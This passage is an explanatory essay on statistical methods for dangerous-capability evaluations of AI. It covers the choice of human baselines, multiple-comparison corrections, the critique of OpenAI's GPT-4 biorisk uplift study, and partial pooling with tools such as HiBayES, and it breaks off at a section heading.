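Even a perfectly measured baseline can come from the wrong group of people for the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to compare AI with the full range of human ability. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want to know about a narrower group.

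Novices are the natural comparison when the worry is that a model could help untrained people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude without its safeguards. The internet-only group's score is a baseline for what people can do without the model.

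An average expert is a better comparison when the worry is that a model could replace consulting a specialist. But there is no agreed definition of an expert. Liu and colleagues used biologists who could also program, and they expect other kinds of expert would get different scores.

Top experts are the relevant baseline when the worry is that a model could do work very few people can do. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, uses such a baseline. Its 24 participants had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best of two equally skilled people averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for the best of 57,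 so one "top human" baseline can be harder to beat than another just because more people attempted each task.

The choice of baseline can completely change the number of exceedances. Suppose that the human scores in the invented data came from average experts, that novices would score 20 points lower in every condition, and that top experts would score 15 points higher. With the same model scores and the same standard error of 10 points, the results would be:

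| Baseline | Model's lead in condition C | Nominal exceedances | What a real lead would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | +38 points | 8 | The model can do something that untrained people mostly can't |
| Average experts | +18 points | 3 | The model might replace some specialist advice |
| Top experts | +3 points | 0 | The model might replace very scarce talent |

A developer could therefore report eight, three or no exceedances for the same model. The top-expert baseline is the least likely to produce a false alarm, but it can be too high. AI Frontiers warns that some companies' thresholds for concern are now so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause serious harm, would fall below them.

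## What does correcting for many comparisons achieve, and what does it cost?

Without correction, the twenty invented conditions contain three nominal exceedances, about two more than chance would produce on average if the model had no real lead. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the lead required in each condition, so chance produces fewer exceedances, but the evaluator also misses more of the real ones.

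A family is a set of comparisons that an evaluator corrects together because a reader would pick out the striking ones from among them. In the running example, the family is all twenty conditions.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. If the model and the people perform equally well in twenty independent conditions, and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, this rate is 64%. A correction can keep it at or below 5%, regardless of which conditions have real leads.

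In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that limiting the chance of even one false positive is often stricter than a researcher needs. A company that screens chemicals as potential drugs can tolerate a few false leads, because it will test the promising chemicals again, but not so many that they overwhelm the second round of tests. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed limiting the false discovery rate. If a researcher declares R results positive and V of them are false, this rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study, with V/R set to zero when R is zero.

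If the model has no real lead anywhere, every declared exceedance is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so a procedure that limits only this rate can be more lenient.

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many evaluations, including those where nothing is declared, so a given declared exceedance can have a much higher chance of being false. Suppose again that the model has no real lead anywhere. In about 90% of evaluations the procedure declares nothing, and in the other 10% everything it declares is false. The average is 10%, but every exceedance an evaluator sees declared is false. This is a serious limitation when exceedances are few and scattered, because the evaluator can't rule out that none of them is real.

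### Four procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With twenty conditions and a 5% error rate, each p-value must be no higher than 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which requires a lead of at least 28.1 points. Condition A, with a lead of 29 points and a p-value of 0.0019, just passes. B and C fall well short. The method works because the chance that at least one of twenty events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and twenty times 0.0025 is 5%.

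*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on the Bonferroni correction while keeping the same limit on the chance of a false positive. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Condition A passes, but B's p-value of 0.018 is far above 0.0026, so the procedure ends there. Holm's method never finds fewer real effects than Bonferroni, and *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls it uniformly better.

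How much Holm's method improves on Bonferroni depends on how many effects are large. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four true effects are six standard errors, two are three standard errors and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both of the three-standard-error effects 44% of the time. Holm's method detects both 57% of the time, because the four largest effects pass first and loosen the cut-offs for the remaining tests. When a model beats the human baseline on only a few scattered tests, the cut-offs hardly change.

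The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate:

1. Choose the limit q, such as 10%.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with q/20, the second smallest with 2q/20, the third with 3q/20 and so on.
4. Find the largest p-value that is no higher than its cut-off. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values positive.

This works because, if an evaluator declares every condition with a p-value up to some cut-off, the expected number of false positives is at most about twenty times that cut-off. A cut-off of 0.036 would admit A, B and C. Twenty times 0.036 is 0.72, and 0.72 false positives among three results is 24%, so all three pass if the limit is 25%. A cut-off of 0.018 would admit A and B, and the same calculation gives 18%. For A alone, it gives 3.7%.

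The fourth procedure is a more cautious version that works however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that it is enough to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, and then proceed as before. For twenty tests, this means dividing q by about 3.6.

| Procedure | Cut-off for A (p = 0.0019) | Cut-off for B (p = 0.018) | Cut-off for C (p = 0.036) | Conditions that pass |
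|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A, B, C |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | A |
| Holm, 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 | A |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | A |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 20% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | A, B |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 25% | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | A, B, C |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 10% | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | None |

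Benjamini and Yekutieli note that researchers may reasonably set q higher than the usual significance levels when the aim is to choose candidates for further research, which can justify limits of 20% or 25%. The evaluator has to choose the limit before seeing the p-values, though, because someone who tries 10%, then 20%, then 25% can get anything from one to three exceedances in this table.

Benjamini and Hochberg compared their method with Bonferroni's using a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients. The trial's researchers reported lower hospital mortality with one treatment, based on a p-value of 0.0095, but mortality was one of 15 related comparisons. Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of 0.0033 or less for each comparison, which three comparisons met and mortality did not. Benjamini-Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and loosens the cut-off with each rank.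 Mortality ranked fourth, so its cut-off at 5% was 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, and it passed.

### When the conditions are correlated

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests depend on one another, but they can be stricter than necessary. If all twenty conditions are compared with the same human score, and the comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of any false positive under Bonferroni is about 3.3% instead of the permitted 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes Bonferroni as a poor fit for AI evaluations in which the comparisons are correlated because they share test questions.

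Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, which covers the running example as long as each condition has its own human attempts. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, the extended result holds if the correlations are zero or positive. They name two applications that closely resemble AI evaluations: comparing several treatments with a single control group, and comparing two treatments within separate subgroups of patients. Benjamini-Hochberg can therefore be used with a shared human baseline, although false positives will still tend to occur together.

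This guarantee does not cover negative correlations. They would arise if an evaluator compared each condition with the average of all twenty instead of with a human score, because a lucky result in one condition would raise the average and make the others look worse.

Two-sided tests, which count a large deficit as well as a large lead, are another exception. Statisticians had believed for twenty years that the procedure was safe for correlated two-sided tests. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found. The false discovery rate in the counterexample is only slightly too high, just above 1.04% when the limit is 1%.

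Benjamini-Yekutieli covers every case, but it is so strict that even condition A would pass only if the limit were above 13%. An evaluator with one-sided tests and a human baseline will usually not need it.

### The cost in missed leads

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. In the running example, the uncorrected test detects a true lead of 20 points 64% of the time, and the Bonferroni-corrected test detects it 21% of the time.

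| True lead | No correction | Bonferroni, 20 conditions | Bonferroni, 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 20 points | 64% | 21% | 10% |
| 30 points | 91% | 58% | 39% |

With a correction for many comparisons, an evaluator who adds conditions to be thorough makes each real lead harder to detect, unless the number of attempts per condition also rises. Suppose the model has true leads of 20 points in three of the twenty conditions. Without correction, the evaluator has a 95% chance of detecting at least one of them. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to 51%, so nearly half of such evaluations would miss all three.

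The leads that do pass also look larger than they are. A true lead of 20 points can pass Bonferroni only if luck adds at least 8 points to it. Partial pooling, which estimates all the conditions in one model, can reduce this exaggeration.

More data can restore the power lost to the correction. Detecting a true lead of 20 points 80% of the time takes about 77 human and 77 model attempts in each condition without correction, and about 166 of each with Bonferroni.

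Benjamini-Hochberg is more powerful than Bonferroni, by an amount that depends on how many of the leads are real. If ten of the twenty conditions had true leads of 20 points, the procedure with a 10% limit would detect about half of them, because each strong result relaxes the cut-off for the others. If only one condition had such a lead, the chance of detecting it would be about 30%, compared with 21% under Bonferroni, and some of that gain comes from using a limit of 10% instead of 5%. The procedure helps least when real leads are rare and isolated, which is the case of greatest interest here.

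*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends Benjamini-Hochberg as the default for anyone who runs many tests and reports which are significant. This is sensible for a first round of testing in which an exceedance leads to a retest. Family-wise control makes more sense if a single false positive would invalidate the conclusion, for example if a developer plans to announce that its model beats experts at one named task.

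### Which comparisons belong in the family?

All these procedures take the number of comparisons as given, so the evaluator has to decide what to count. Condition A passes the Bonferroni correction in a family of 26 conditions but fails in a family of 27. A developer who wanted fewer exceedances could make A fail by adding seven conditions in which the model was bound to do badly.

Benjamini-Hochberg is vulnerable to the opposite trick, which is to add easy conditions in which the model is far ahead of people. Suppose an evaluator adds ten of them. In the new family of thirty, B has the twelfth smallest p-value and C the thirteenth. At a limit of 10%, their cut-offs rise to 0.040 and 0.043, and both pass, although their own results have not changed.

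Researchers can disagree heatedly about which comparisons to correct together as a family. A 1979 study compared children with different levels of lead in their teeth on 35 outcomes, which the researchers divided into teachers' ratings, intelligence test scores, and measures of verbal processing and reaction time. Benjamini and Yekutieli recount that critics wanted the researchers to correct for all 35 outcomes together instead of within each of the three groups. With a family-wise method, correcting for all 35 together reduces the number of positive findings from six to two. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, both approaches give nine positive findings.

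The US school assessment known as NAEP faces this problem on a larger scale, because readers want to compare many states and groups of pupils. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the assessment, has a fixed rule, which prevents anyone from choosing the family of tests to suit the results. NCES's *Comparison of Multiple Groups* defines the family in most cases as every possible test in the comparison, but comparing several years does not make it larger.

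NAEP used only Bonferroni before 1996 and has used only Benjamini-Hochberg since 1998. NCES's *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) Procedure* attributes the change to Benjamini-Hochberg's greater power, since family-wise methods like Bonferroni are conservative for large families of comparisons. With fifty states, for example, comparing one state with the other 49 requires a p-value of 0.001 under Bonferroni, while comparing every state with every other involves 1,225 comparisons and requires a p-value of 0.00004. The same two states can therefore differ significantly in one analysis and not in the other. *Controlling error in multiple comparisons* (1999) tried three corrections on NAEP data and found that conclusions about a given pair changed less with the size of the family under Benjamini-Hochberg.

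NCES discusses a difference in NAEP results only if it is significant after correction. This practice would be a poor model for dangerous capability evaluations. A developer that followed it with a 10% limit would leave conditions B and C out of its report, even though neither the data nor the correction shows that the model has no lead there.

Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, so AI researchers seldom have to defend their choice of family. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *CLAWSBENCH*, they tested six models on 44 office tasks, such as sorting email and updating calendars, and measured how often the models succeeded and how often they acted unsafely. They applied Holm's method separately within each research question. One family had 33 tests of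 whether a set of instructions and tool guides improved performance, and another had three tests comparing tasks that used one service with tasks that used several. The family for ranking the models had 45 tests, because six models make 15 pairs and each pair was compared on three measures.

In the family of 45 tests, the smallest p-value for task success was 0.006, for a gap of 24 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Holm's method requires 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so the gap did not pass. If Li and colleagues had planned only to test whether Flash-Lite was worse than each of the other five models, the first cut-off would have been 0.05/5, or 0.01, and the gap would have passed. They still write that Flash-Lite clearly trails, which is probably true, but their correction doesn't support it. The failed tests don't show that the six models are equally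 good either.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of how models write code for data analysis, follows a similar plan using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a main family of 252 comparisons and a separate family for each secondary question.

Tying the family to a question works well if the evaluator names the questions in advance. For dangerous capabilities, it is natural to group comparisons by the decision their results will inform. If an exceedance in any of the twenty conditions would trigger the same safeguards, all twenty belong in one family. Separate families are defensible if biology results determine one set of safeguards and cyberattack results another.

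Splitting the comparisons into families increases the overall risk of a false alarm. Three independent families, each with a family-wise error rate of 5%, have a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that, in contrast, a false discovery rate below 5% in each family also keeps the overall rate below 5%, provided that the families are large and each includes at least one real effect. Scattered exceedances may well violate theQsecond condition, since a developer might test a model in several domains and find no real lead in most of them.

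### Correcting in support of "no difference"

Corrections protect against reporting a difference that isn't there. But when a researcher hopes to show that two things are the same, a correction makes that result easier to get.

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had people and AI judges hold conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 15 tasks and rate the quality. Each AI judge played an invented character, and between three and ten people rated each task. The study compares how the two groups score a chatbot, not how capable they are, but it has the same structure as an evaluation with 15 conditions.

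Six of the 15 uncorrected p-values are below 0.05. The AI judges gave higher scores than people in four of these tasks and lower scores in the other two. After a Bonferroni correction, only two differences remain significant, and Jung and Na report no significant difference in the other 13 tasks.

Under Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, all six survive:

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off (rank × 0.10/15) | No higher than its own cut-off? |
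|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0133 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0267 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.0333 | No |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.0400 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.063 | 0.0467 | No |

The fifth result misses its own cut-off but counts as positive because the sixth meets its cut-off. If the sixth p-value had been 0.041, only four differences would have counted as positive, and with a limit of 5% only two do. It is therefore reasonable to say that the judges differ on at least two tasks and probably on several more. Tests with so few raters would miss most differences of moderate size, so the other 13 tasks are not evidence that the judges agree.

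Jung and Na recognise that failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish equality, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a margin set in advance. They found that an AI judge and a person disagree about as much as two people do, to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much better evidence for their main claim than the corrected p-values, but it concerns the average over all 15 tasks and is weak evidence about any single task.

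### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

A correction had the same reassuring effect in an early and widely reported test of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

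Each participant attempted five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

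OpenAI ran a one-sided test for each metric, on each task, in each group, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, though it said the model might help experts find information. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that metric, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

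Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make fifty comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each p-value had to be below 0.001 to count as significant. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, such a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect exceeded one standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also warned that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, whereas a false negative may do far more harm in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

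### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called the Bonferroni correction needless and inappropriate. He argued that it is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many unrelated hypotheses and reports the one that worked. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy answers that question, and OpenAI reported that this test was significant. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identified the correction as the core objection to the study.

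Marcus is right about the main question, whether GPT-4 helped overall, because answering it doesn't require knowing which of the five tasks improved. Benjamini and Hochberg similarly argued in 1995 that a conclusion that a medical treatment is better overall can still be right if a few of its separate benefits are false positives, so guarding against even one is too strict. OpenAI's correction suited the question of which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but OpenAI used the result to answer whether it helped overall.

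This argument has a limit, because accuracy was one of five metrics and there were two groups of participants. If OpenAI had not singled out total accuracy before seeing the results, some correction would still be needed, though a much milder one than for fifty tests. Marcus notes that OpenAI did not report the p-value, so outside readers can't tell whether total accuracy would have been statistically significant after that correction.

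A test of the total is good at detecting a modest gain spread over all the tasks, but it can miss a large gain in one, such as the lead in condition A. An evaluator who is worried about both patterns should plan one test of the total and a separate family of tests on the individual conditions, corrected for multiple comparisons.

Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. One is that, on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as a level of concern. Marcus compared this pattern to getting five tails in five coin flips, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

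That calculation assumes that the five tasks are independent, but the same fifty experts did all of them. If the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task even if the model were useless. If the correlation between one person's scores on any two tasks is 0.3, the chance that all five comparisons favour GPT-4 by luck is about 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is one in six. Correlations of this size are plausible. Walsh describes a similar study by the RAND Corporation, in which a team unusually skilled at using language models scored almost twice as high as comparable teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Testing each person's total score avoids the problem, because each person contributes only one number.

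Marcus also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model might make experts four times as likely to succeed. By Fisher's exact test, a random division of the fifty experts would put at least four of the five successes in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. That figure makes no allowance for Marcus having picked this task out of five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −4 to +28 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one.

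The evidence that GPT-4 helped therefore rests mainly on total accuracy, and the study could not show which tasks it helped with. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test. If the true success rates on the formulation task were 4% and 16%, an uncorrected test would need about 75 experts in each group, three times as many as OpenAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Walsh says OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so 150 experts working about three hours each would cost roughly $45,000. But OpenAI had another reason to keep the study small, because every additional participant would learn something about how to make a biological threat.

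## What does estimating all the conditions together, or partial pooling, add?

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not change the leads, so condition A's lead is +29 points under every correction procedure. But A had the largest lead of the twenty conditions, and the largest result is usually partly due to luck. Partial pooling uses the other nineteen conditions as evidence about which leads are plausible, and estimates how much of A's lead is likely to remain after allowing for that luck.

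Partial pooling is a compromise between two extremes. With no pooling, the evaluator estimates each condition from its own data alone, which gives A a lead of 29 points with a standard error of 10 and leaves all the noise in the estimate. With complete pooling, the evaluator assumes that the true lead is the same everywhere, which rules out an isolated strength from the start and gives every condition the average of −3.3 points. Partial pooling gives each condition its own estimate but pulls it toward the average, more strongly when the data are noisier. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

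### The shrinkage formula

The simplest version is the normal hierarchical model, which makes two assumptions. First, the measured lead y in a condition is the true lead θ plus random noise with variance σ². In the running example, the standard error is 10 points, so σ² is 100. Second, the true leads follow a normal distribution across conditions, with mean μ and variance τ².

The variances of independent sources add, so the variance of the measured leads should be about τ² + σ². The twenty measured leads have a variance of 198. Subtracting the noise variance, σ² = 100, leaves 98 for τ², so the true leads have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

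The evaluator now has two pieces of information about the true lead in a condition: the measurement y, with variance σ², and the average μ, from which true leads typically differ with variance τ². The best estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance:

estimate = (y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

which is the same as

estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (y − μ)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of each condition's deviation from the average that remains in its estimate. Here it is 98/198, or about half. Condition A is 32.3 points above the average of −3.3, so about 16 of those points remain and its estimate is +12.7.

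The posterior distribution describes the uncertainty about the true lead that remains after taking the data into account. Its variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²), which here gives a standard deviation of 7.0 points.

| Condition | Measured lead | Partially pooled estimate | Probability that the true lead is above zero | Probability that it is above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +29 | +12.7 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
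| B | +21 | +8.8 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| C | +18 | +7.3 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| D | +8 | +2.3 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| J | −5 | −4.1 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| T | −24 | −13.6 | 0.03 | Under 0.001 |

If the assumptions hold, each of these figures is the probability that the AI model is really ahead, which a p-value is not. The same analysis also gives results that a corrected test can't. There is about a 73% chance that the leads in A, B and C are all real. Adding up the probabilities for all twenty conditions gives about seven true leads, most of them small. If the smallest lead that matters is 10 points, the lead in A probably exceeds it and those in B and C probably don't.

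Estimates shrink less when there is more data. If A's lead of 29 points came from 200 attempts per side instead of 50, 80% of the deviation would remain and A's estimate would be about +22. With ten attempts per side, it would be about +2.

### How certain is the spread?

These figures treat the mean and spread of the true leads as known, but both are estimated from twenty results. Uncertainty about the mean matters little, since it raises the posterior standard deviation from 7.0 to just 7.2 points. Uncertainty about the spread matters much more, because a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the true leads runs from about 4 to 18 points. Across that interval, the estimates would keep from 13% to 76% of each result's deviation from the mean, and A's estimated lead would range from about 1 point to about 21.

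A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the possible spreads instead of choosing one. It requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each spread is before the data come in. If the evaluator treats all spreads as equally plausible beforehand, the probabilities of a true lead in A, B and C fall from 0.96, 0.89 and 0.85 to about 0.91, 0.84 and 0.80.

If all the conditions share one human score, an error in that score doesn't affect the differences between conditions. When estimating the spread, the evaluator should therefore subtract only the AI model's share of the noise variance, which is 50. The error in the human score remains in the average, and pooling can't remove it.

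### Does partial pooling make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good hierarchical model usually removes the need for a separate correction. Corrections guard against declaring an effect when the true effect is exactly zero, which they say it hardly ever is in social science and education. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

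Partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other, whereas a classical correction only widens their intervals. The differences between the estimates shrink faster than the uncertainty in those differences. In the running example, the difference between any two conditions, measured in standard errors, falls to about 70% of its original value. The pooled 95% interval for condition A runs from about −1 to +26 points, so unlike the unpooled interval, it includes zero.

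Gelman and colleagues tested the idea with simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight schools. The most successful school had a measured gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15, which partial pooling reduced to 11. In the simulations, the true effects differed between schools by a standard deviation of 5 points, which is small compared with the noise. The researchers compared every pair of schools in each of 1,000 simulated studies:

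| | No pooling, no correction | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right direction | 63% | 89% |
| Studies with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

When the real differences are large, partial pooling does little to hide them. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed state averages from the NAEP school assessment with partial pooling and found more differences between states than the official analysis, which used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They object that classical corrections don't account for how clear the evidence is that the states differ.

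There are several good replies to this argument. One, which Gelman and colleagues accept, is that true zeros occur in some fields, such as genetics, where most genes may have no connection with a disease. In AI evaluations, it would be a strange coincidence if a model and a group of experts were exactly equally good at a task. But switching between two prompts could easily make no difference to a model's performance, so the argument is stronger for some comparisons than for others.

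Partial pooling, like a classical correction, can't account for tests that the evaluator doesn't report. If an evaluator reports only the best of five equally good prompts in every condition, the average lead will be about 8 points too high, so shrinking the estimates toward it won't remove the error.

The most important reply is that Bonferroni's limit on false positives holds whatever the true leads are, while the accuracy of a partially pooled estimate depends on whether the assumed distribution is roughly right. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts more of a burden on the statistical model. The model's central assumption is exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger lead in one condition than in another.

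The conditions in AI evaluations are often not exchangeable, because an evaluation may cross several topics with several tools and languages. Gelman and colleagues say they would not treat a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as 120 exchangeable groups. They still expect hierarchical models to replace classical corrections in such studies, but acknowledge that these models are harder to build.

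It makes sense to use both methods for scattered exceedances. A partially pooled estimate better indicates how large a lead is, while a corrected test better supports a claim that must hold whatever the other conditions look like.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results, which are usually nested, with repeated attempts grouped by question, questions by topic and topics by broader domain. The framework is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are becoming common because a single agentic task, in which a model takes many steps with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars.

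The first example in the HiBayES paper estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES treats the two domains as equally informative about overall performance, so its overall estimate lies midway between 47% and 84%, with a wide interval.

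The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES found clear differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests did. This is unsurprising because each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and shrinkage changes estimates little when there is so much data.

The third example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agentic tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task. The models mostly succeeded in every attempt at a task or in none, a pattern that a standard binomial model fits badly. The researchers therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the work, reports that this version fitted the data better and that more reasoning effort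 improved some models' performance.

Luettgau and colleagues state that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in a single statistical model. The replies to Gelman and colleagues apply here too, and the choice of prior matters a great deal. In the first two examples, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points when success rates are near one half. The data from thousands of questions easily outweighed this prior. But an equally tight prior on the leads in the running example would pull the estimate for condition A from +12.7 to about zero. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model.

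One of their rules for interpreting results is also risky in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They conclude that two performers are equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose people succeed in 210 of 500 attempts and an AI model succeeds in 5 of 10. The interval is about 38% to 46% for people and about 23% to 77% for the model. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, even though the model could be 30 points ahead. An equivalence test against a margin set in advance avoids this mistake.

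### Hierarchical models and bootstraps

The main alternative for nested data is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and measures how much the result changes. The simplest version resamples individual attempts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, warns that this greatly understates the uncertainty, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

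*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two better versions of the bootstrap. For a human baseline with ten people and five attempts each, a cluster bootstrap draws ten people at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all five attempts by each. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws each person's attempts, which gives more conservative intervals.

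*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual questions, a cluster bootstrap, and the hierarchical models in HiBayES. The first two methods ignore the nested structure of the data, and they gave biased estimates that could lead to false claims of a difference between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounts for this structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

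This stability is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a prior makes an estimate less sensitive to the data whether or not the prior is right. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that evaluators can find it hard to express what they know as a prior, and that hierarchical models take more computing than a bootstrap. But these models can represent correlations between tasks, which the bootstrap in that paper ignores.

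A bootstrap describes the uncertainty around condition A's 29-point lead but leaves the estimate at about 29. That estimate is probably too high because A came top, and only a method that pools information between conditions addresses this.

### Small subgroups of a benchmark

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested partial pooling against known answers. They used empirical Bayes, the form of partial pooling in the running example, which estimates the typical value and the spread from the data. They pulled each subgroup's estimate toward a prediction based on features such as the subgroup's topic and the AI model's stated confidence, rather than toward one average for all subgroups.

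The researchers tested four small language models on benchmarks with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups each. 1,000 times, they drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, estimated the accuracy in every subgroup, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was 30% lower with empirical Bayes than with separate estimates for each subgroup, and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. Most of them contained the true value at least 90% of the time, a little short of the intended 95%.

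This is good evidence that partial pooling works on real AI benchmarks, with two qualifications. First, topic features contributed little to the predictions. Most of the benefit came from knowing which AI model was answering and how confident it was, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that results on similar topics will be similar. Second, the reported improvement is an average over all subgroups, and a method can be more accurate on average but much less accurate for a subgroup unlike the rest.

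### When shrinkage hides a real capability

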